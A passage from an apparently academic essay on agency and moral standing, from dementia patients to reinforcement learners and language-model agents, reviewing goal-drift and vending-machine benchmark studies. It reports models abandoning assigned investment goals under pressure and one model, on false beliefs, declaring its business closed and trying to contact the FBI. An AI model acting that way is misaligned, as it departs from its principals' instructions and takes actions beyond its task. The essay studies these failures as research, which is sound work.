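Rebecca Dresser, a professor of law and medical ethics, replied in 1995 that Margo's present interests should come first. People who sign such documents often know little about what living with dementia will be like, and by the time they find out, they can't revise their instructions. Dresser also doubted that most people think about their lives as a whole, as Dworkin assumed. *Remaining True to Ourselves* quotes a strong version of the view that present interests count, on which an incompetent patient's interests always depend on her present capacities. On that view, a loss of privacy can't harm someone who can no longer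 mind it.

Jaworska accepted much of Dworkin's reasoning but rejected his premise about what patients can no longer do. Suppose the woman with the orchard once signed a document refusing antibiotics if she developed dementia. She now has pneumonia and says she wants to live to see the blossom. Dworkin would follow the document. Dresser would treat her. Jaworska would also treat her if she wants to see the blossom because she still thinks the orchard matters. But if she only enjoys looking at flowers and can no longer value anything, Jaworska's argument gives no reason to set the document aside.

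Jaworska's distinction is real, but a nurse might find it very hard to apply. "I want to see the blossom" could express either state of mind, and a patient who has trouble finding words may not be able to explain which. A mistake could also kill the patient. That seems a good reason to give her the benefit of the doubt.

All three positions are compatible with Margo still being an agent of some kind. She chose to pick up her book and eat her sandwich. Dworkin claimed that she had lost the kind of agency that would give her present choices authority over her earlier ones.

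### Does moral standing lapse too?

A being has moral standing if others ought to take its interests into account for its own sake. In *Animals and the Agency Account of Moral Status*, Wilcox (2020) argues that agency, which he defines as the capacity for intentional action, is necessary and sufficient for moral standing. This might seem to imply that people lose their standing as they lose their agency.

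Wilcox avoids much of the difficulty by arguing that all sentient beings are agents and all agents are sentient. By "sentient" he means able to have pleasant or unpleasant experiences. He thinks an experience is pleasant because it gives a being something it wants for its own sake, so any sentient being must have desires. If it also has something like a belief, such as a mental map of where to find food, it has a reason to act. Conversely, he argues that nobody could act on purpose without wanting something for its own sake, and that getting it would be pleasant, so every agent is sentient.

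On this account, an agent must be able to act on its reasons but doesn't always have to do so. People keep their moral standing while they sleep, and so did KD in his condition. Wilcox also counts people with locked-in syndrome as agents. They are conscious but almost completely paralysed, yet they can still do mental arithmetic or try to remember a friend's birthday.

Severe akinetic mutism could be a counterexample. A patient might feel pain but respond to no prompting, with a mind as empty as the professor said his was. She would seem to be sentient without being able to act, even in thought. Wilcox could reply that her capacity is only blocked, but that won't help if the damage is permanent and no drug works. Or he could say that she feels the pain but doesn't mind it, and so isn't sentient in his sense. Emotions often fade in auto-activation deficit, which gives this reply some support.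 Scientific American quotes a retired teacher who called her nephew's death tragic but "not such a big deal". But Schmidt and colleagues' patients still reacted to money that didn't move them to act, and a patient might likewise mind a pain that she does nothing about. A doctor who wrongly assumed that she didn't mind it might leave her without painkillers.

Timpe argues that agency comes in degrees because the abilities it involves, such as self-control and reasoning, do too. If moral standing varied with agency, the professor would have mattered less after his strokes, which is hard to believe. Wilcox more plausibly holds that beings with the same kind of standing can have claims of different strengths. Someone who can't foresee the effects of her actions has a weaker claim to make her own choices. Carers can therefore stop a woman with dementia from walking out into the snow in her nightdress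 without implying that she matters less than they do.

However, honouring the claim to be left alone could have harmed Mr M. His wife said that he would have starved if she hadn't intervened, and her nagging helped him to act. Leaving him alone would not have respected any choice of his, because he wasn't choosing to go without food.

People who base moral standing on sentience alone can more simply explain why nobody should have left the young woman on the beach. The sun was hurting her, and on their view it doesn't matter whether she could have started to move by herself. They find it harder to explain why it is wrong to override someone's choices when doing so causes that person no harm, and Wilcox sees this as an advantage of his own account.

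Neither account gives any standing to a patient who has permanently lost both consciousness and the capacity to act. Hershenov (2016) does, because he bases moral status on the kind of healthy life a being is designed to live, whether or not it has ever shown rationality. He objects that views like Dworkin's can't explain why we should cure people in comas or with extreme dementia if we could. But a cure would benefit the person who recovered, and we might also owe it to the person who fell ill. We can have obligations to someone's earlier self even if no cure is possible. A man who promised his wife he would look after her orchard still has a reason to water the trees when she is in a permanent coma.

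## Do AI systems meet the criteria, and do they stop meeting them?

A chatbot does nothing until somebody types a question, a little like Mr M, who came to dinner only when his wife told him to. But Mr M still had goals of his own, such as avoiding drowning, and people disagree about whether a chatbot has any. The answer may depend on the kind of AI system. A traditional chess program searches through possible moves using rules that a programmer wrote. A reinforcement learner plays a game repeatedly and adjusts its play according to the score. A chatbot answers one question and stops, while a language model with tools and notes can work on a task for hours or days.

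Some accounts of agency treat all four systems alike. The intentional stance works on each to some extent, because we can predict much of their behavior by assuming that the chess program wants to win and the chatbot wants to answer the question. None maintains its own existence, so none is an agent under Barandiaran and colleagues' definition. The causal test separates them by whether they would adapt if their actions had different effects. An ordinary chess program would play the same moves if somebody secretly changed the rules so that checkmate lost the game, whereas a language model with tools can detect that a command now has the opposite effect and stop using it.

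### Learning from what happens next

Butlin counts reinforcement learners as agents because they learn from what their outputs lead to. Unlike a program that labels photographs, they are given only a score, never the correct answer. Their outputs also affect the situations they face later, so to do well they have to learn actions whose benefits come only after further steps.

A common method, Q-learning, shows how this works. Suppose a game starts in a corridor. Going left earns 1 point and ends the game. Going right earns nothing but leads to a room, where opening a chest earns 10 points and ends the game. The program keeps an estimate of what each action is worth, starting at zero. After each action it calculates an error,

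reward + 0.9 × (estimate for the best next action) − (estimate for this action),

and then changes its estimate by, say, half the error. The 0.9 makes later points count slightly less than immediate ones. If the program happens to go right in its first three games, its estimates change as follows.

| After game | Going right | Opening the chest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 8.75 |

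Going right never earns a point by itself, so its estimated value rises only because of what it leads to. After two games, that estimate is already higher than the 1 point that going left can earn. Butlin calls this sensitivity to instrumental value, and holds that a system is an agent if it has learned to produce its outputs this way.

A traditional chess program fails this test, even though it looks many moves ahead, because a programmer gave it the rules and it learned nothing. AlphaZero passes because it learned to play at champion level by playing against itself. Butlin also considers a program that learns to copy a reinforcement learner by studying a list of its moves. The copy would behave the same way, but Butlin denies that it is an agent because its training never took account of what the moves led to. Dretske had to draw a similar conclusion about two birds with identical brains,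 and it is no easier to accept here, since a system's history seems to explain where its goal came from, not whether it is pursuing one now.

The devaluation test for rats also works on these programs. Suppose somebody changes the chest so that opening it loses the program 10 points, then starts the program in the room so that it learns this. The estimate for the chest drops below zero. But the estimate for going right is still 4.5, so in the next game the program goes right, just as the overtrained rats kept pressing for pellets they no longer wanted. A program that had learned a model of the game and used it to look ahead would calculate that going right was now worth 0.9 × (−10) = −9 and go left. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, counts reinforcement learners in general as minimal agents, but thinks we can reasonably describe the ones that look ahead as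 acting for reasons.

Language models are harder to classify. Butlin denies that a model trained only to predict the next word is an agent, because its guesses during training have no effect on the text that follows. But developers usually go on to train chatbots by reinforcement learning, rewarding answers that people like. If each word counts as an output, the model's outputs affect its later inputs, because it reads its own words as it writes. But if the whole answer counts as one output and nobody replies, there is no later input to affect. A chatbot whose developers rewarded only single answers is therefore a borderline case. A model fits the conditions much better if developers reward it for completing long tasks with tools, because what it searches for at one step determines what it reads at the next.

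### Five dimensions of agency

A single test may be too crude for systems this varied. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, proposes five dimensions instead.

- Goal-directedness, in the minimal sense, means that attributing goals to a system helps to predict or explain it. A system has more of it if it compares the values of possible outcomes.
- Autonomy is the ability to start acting without a prompt and, at a higher level, to rely on what one has learned.
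- Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without somebody else carrying out the action.
- Planning is the ability to work towards distant goals, and counts only if the system has learned which steps lead where.
- Intentionality is acting for reasons, for which it is enough to have beliefs and be able to reflect on one's reasons and revise them.

Dung gives only some of the verdicts below, and the others apply his criteria. The reinforcement learner is one that plays a video game.

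| | Chess program | Reinforcement learner | Chatbot, one question | Language model with tools and memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | High, within chess | Moderate, or high if it looks ahead | Low | High on many tasks |
| Autonomy | Very low | Moderate | Very low | Moderate, once it has a task |
| Efficacy | Low | Low, in a virtual world | None | Moderate or high, depending on the tools |
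| Planning | None that it learned | Some | Little | Considerable |
| Intentionality | None | Doubtful | Disputed | Disputed |

On Dung's view, one system has more agency overall than another only if it does at least as well on every dimension and better on at least one. The language model with tools therefore has more agency than the chatbot. The chess program and a reinforcement learner that doesn't look ahead can't be ranked overall, because each does better than the other on some dimension. Dung also holds that any system with even minimal goal-directedness is an agent. This makes the chess program a limited kind of agent, whereas Butlin says it isn't an agent.

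In *Agency in Humans and AI*, a University of Michigan working paper updated in July 2026, Chai and Railton (2025) use seven capacities in a similar way. They are willing to call a robot vacuum cleaner an agent as long as nobody forgets how limited it is. They use a request for a cinema ticket to show how a chatbot differs from an agent built on the same sort of language model. The chatbot can only respond to what the user types, whereas the agent might look up show times, read reviews, consider what the user has liked before and buy the ticket, without being told to take each step.

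In *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, Bent (2025) reserves the word for systems that have a lasting effect on their surroundings, pursue goals through several steps and keep track of the situation between interactions. These criteria exclude basic chatbots.

The entries for intentionality are the least certain. A language model can give reasons for what it did and criticise them, but it might have made them up afterwards. *Interrogating artificial agency* (Wong 2025) argues that we need to look at both behaviour and internal structure. In one experiment, people who talked to GPT-4 judged it to be human 54% of the time, compared with 67% for real humans. Wong says that researchers remained unconvinced that ChatGPT was an agent, partly because it did badly on puzzles that require abstract reasoning. Poor performance on these puzzles was a weak reason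 for doubt even before models improved, because cats can't do them either. Wong argues more convincingly that we would stop judging a system to be an agent if we found nothing inside it that could support that judgement, as with Block's machine that looks up every reply.

### Borrowed goals

A passenger tells a driverless taxi where to go, and the taxi chooses only the route. Chai and Railton say people still set most of the goals of AI agents in this way. Wong discusses the view that the agency of such machines is parasitic on human agency because they act on behalf of people. Some sceptics go further and say an AI system does things only in the sense that detergent cleans stains.

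Wong replies that a machine that acts on somebody's behalf still acts. Dung adds that a general account of agency should allow for different origins, because otherwise it would rule out artificial agents before anyone had examined them. Suppose a woman asks a program to find her a flat, then decides to stay where she is and forgets about the program. It keeps comparing rents and writing to landlords, and tries another district when the first has nothing suitable. She gave the program its goal but is no longer pursuing it, so if anything is still looking for a flat, it is the program.

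The objection is stronger if it concerns whether a system can reject or revise its goals. A night watchman can decide that guarding the warehouse is wrong and resign, but the taxi can't decide not to go to the airport. Chai and Railton point out that goals from outside are not essential to agency, and that people and other natural agents revise their ultimate goals as well as their plans. But if agency required this ability, bacteria would not be agents, so it makes more sense to require it for rational agency than for minimal agency.

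### Which part is the agent?

Three things could count as the AI agent. The first is the weights, the numbers a model acquires in training, which are only a file until a computer runs them. The second is a run, one episode in which the model works on something. The third is the whole program, which includes the model, its instructions, tools and notes, and a loop that feeds the result of each action back to the model.

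A model's weights are a poor candidate for an agent. If a buyer and a seller used the same model to haggle over a bicycle, one run would try to lower the price and the other would try to raise it. The weights therefore have no single goal about the price, although training may have given both runs some common tendencies, such as trying to be helpful. Butlin likewise applies the word "agent" to particular working systems and not to algorithms.

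In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) favours treating something like the whole program as the agent. A language model alone turns a prompt into a response and retains nothing, whereas in an agent the model runs in a lasting loop of perceiving, reasoning and acting. Whether we count the model or the program as the agent matters because the same event can end one and leave the other intact.

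| What happens | The weights | The run | The whole program |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task finishes | Unchanged | Ends | Waits for another task |
| Somebody clears the conversation but keeps the instructions and notes | Unchanged | Ends | Resumes the task from its notes |
| Somebody clears the instructions and notes too | Unchanged | Ends | Loses this goal but can take on another |
| Somebody installs a newer model | Replaced | Ends | Can resume the task |
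| Somebody disconnects the tools | Unchanged | Continues | Keeps its goal but can't act on the outside world |

A run that ends has stopped for good, like the robot that switches off when it reaches its rock. A program waiting for a task is more like the heating controller whose owner deleted all its targets. It has nothing to pursue but can start again without anyone rebuilding it. Clearing a program's notes mid-task ends that pursuit but leaves the capacity to act. Disconnecting its tools reduces what Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, call empowerment, a measure of how much a system's actions can affect what it later observes.

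Foster remarks that an operating system treats the end of a process as an event, not a decision based on the value of continuing. The computer stops a program in much the same way whether the program has finished its task or is halfway through.

Chai and Railton say nobody has worked out what unifies an AI "self", but they don't think we have to do that first. Companies can pursue goals, own property and pay fines without having a single mind, and Chai and Railton suggest we could treat AI agents the same way. In this comparison, installing a newer model is like replacing a company's staff.

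Developers often stop adjusting a model's weights before they release it. If an agent had to be able to keep learning in this way, many systems would no longer be agents when released. Butlin rejects this requirement because the system's outputs still result from what it learned. That seems right, since an animal that could no longer learn might still hunt.

### When a fund manager changes its goal

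People can delete a program's goal, but a program can also move away from its goal while its instructions remain in place. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested how far language models do this by putting four models from 2024 in charge of a simulated investment fund. In one version, the instructions told the model to minimise the emissions of the companies the fund invested in, while emails and news articles pressed it to make more money. No message directly ordered it to change its goal.

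The drift score was the share of its budget a model invested in suitable companies without any pressure, minus the share it invested under pressure. A fall from 80% to 60%, for example, gave a score of 0.2. With simple instructions to minimise emissions, the scores after 30 rounds of trading ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. When profit was the original goal and the messages argued for lower emissions, they ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Telling the models to pursue only the original goal reduced drift significantly in every case.

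Some of this may not mean that the model lost its underlying goal. The messages worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, for instance by suggesting that higher profits would help pension funds. A model that had learned above all to be helpful might still be pursuing that aim when it changed its investments. A human fund manager who took her clients' complaints seriously might also change her investments.

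In a harder version, the models had to make money first and then, once the fund reached a certain size, return to reducing emissions and sell its shares in polluting companies. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of making money. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, even after 64 rounds, though it sometimes failed to sell a few of the old ones. When no messages pressured it, Claude 3.5 Haiku kept doing part of its task, buying almost entirely the right shares, but increasingly failed to sell the polluting ones.

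The models seem to have drifted largely because they repeated what they had been doing. Putting a long stretch of meaningless text between the instructions and the test caused much less drift. Replacing a model's earlier actions with random sentences caused more drift as the number of sentences grew, although Arike and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive. If they are right, the models were acting from something like habit, like the woman who turned towards her office on a Saturday.

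In a further experiment, one model took over a run that another had started. GPT-4o mini kept to the goal better when it continued from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's work than from its own. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes bought the wrong shares when it took over from GPT-4o mini, which it had never done otherwise. Most of these differences were not statistically significant, and the two models still behaved quite differently. But the experiment suggests that how well a model keeps to its goal depends partly on what has happened during the run, not only on its weights.

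The drift score can't show whether a model has switched to another goal or stopped pursuing any goal. Suppose a model invests its whole budget in low-emission companies when it isn't under pressure.

| What it later does with its budget | Low-emission | High-emission | Unspent | Drift score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tries to serve both goals | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.5 |
| Swaps emissions for profit | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1 |
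| Stops investing | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1 |

In the experiment with random sentences, a model that only produced more nonsense would also have scored 1, because it could no longer use its trading tools. Such a model would be much closer to ceasing to act than one that switched its goal to profit. At the end, the researchers also asked each model what its goal was. In the harder version with added pressure, GPT-4o mini usually named something close to profit, which suggests that it had swapped its goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never gave such an answer.

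### Months of selling drinks

Backlund and Petersson (2025), in *Vending-Bench*, had models run a simulated vending machine. Each model started with $500 and paid a fee of $2 a day. The model had to find suppliers by email, order stock, fill the machine and set prices. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages, often covering several months of simulated time. One person also did the task, for five hours.

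| | Average final worth | Worst run | Share of the run before sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 82% |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 80% |
| Human, one run | $844 | $844 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 50% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | $274 | 16% |

Each model, on average, stopped selling before the end. Backlund and Petersson found no clear connection between these failures and when the model's memory filled up.

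An AI system running a vending machine can fail to sell anything and still be pursuing a goal. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet assumed that its orders had arrived when they hadn't, so it had nothing to put in the machine. It also wrongly believed that ten days without sales would end the business. It searched for a support team that didn't exist, announced by email that the business was closing, and tried to contact the FBI when the $2 fee continued. Switching from trying to make money to trying to stop the charges was a bad decision based on false beliefs, but the model was clearly still pursuing a goal.

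The quiet periods in o3-mini's runs look more like a lapse. For days at a time it moved on to the next day without ordering or restocking. It might have been waiting for a delivery, or have dropped the goal of making money, or have stopped pursuing any goal. To find out, a researcher could tell it that a delivery had arrived and see whether it restocked the machine. The program that ran the models already reminded them to continue whenever they failed to use a tool, much as Mr M's wife prompted him.

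If a model kept repeating itself no matter what anyone told it, that run would no longer be pursuing anything. The whole program might still be able to act, since someone could start a new run from its notes.

These models are now old. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, October 2026) gave a much harder test to five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Each managed 20 machines for 180 simulated days, with 1,372 products to choose from, a shared warehouse and a starting balance of 40,000 yuan. Deliveries took three days, each visit to a machine cost 35 yuan, and selling an expired product brought a fine of 1,000 yuan. The models could keep a notebook, which stayed intact when the program shortened their earlier conversation.

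Four of the five models did worse than a program that managed stock by fixed rules. Shi and colleagues report that models struggled to choose feasible actions, commit money to stock, and use feedback to improve their policies. These sound like the mistakes of managers who are still trying to make money. The test doesn't measure how often newer models drop or swap their goals, so it can't show whether they keep to a goal better than 2024 models did.

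Profit is also a poor measure of agency. It would rank the program with fixed rules as more of an agent than four of the language models. A manager that did nothing would pay 14,400 yuan in machine rent over the 180 days and finish with 25,600, which is more than a busy manager would have left after buying too much stock that expired. A better test of whether a model still had its goal would be to offer it an easy profit, such as a customer willing to pay double for drinks already in the warehouse. A struggling manager that still had the goal of making money should accept. One that had switched to another goal might refuse but keep working toward the new goal, while one that no longer pursued anything wouldn't respond to an offer of any kind.
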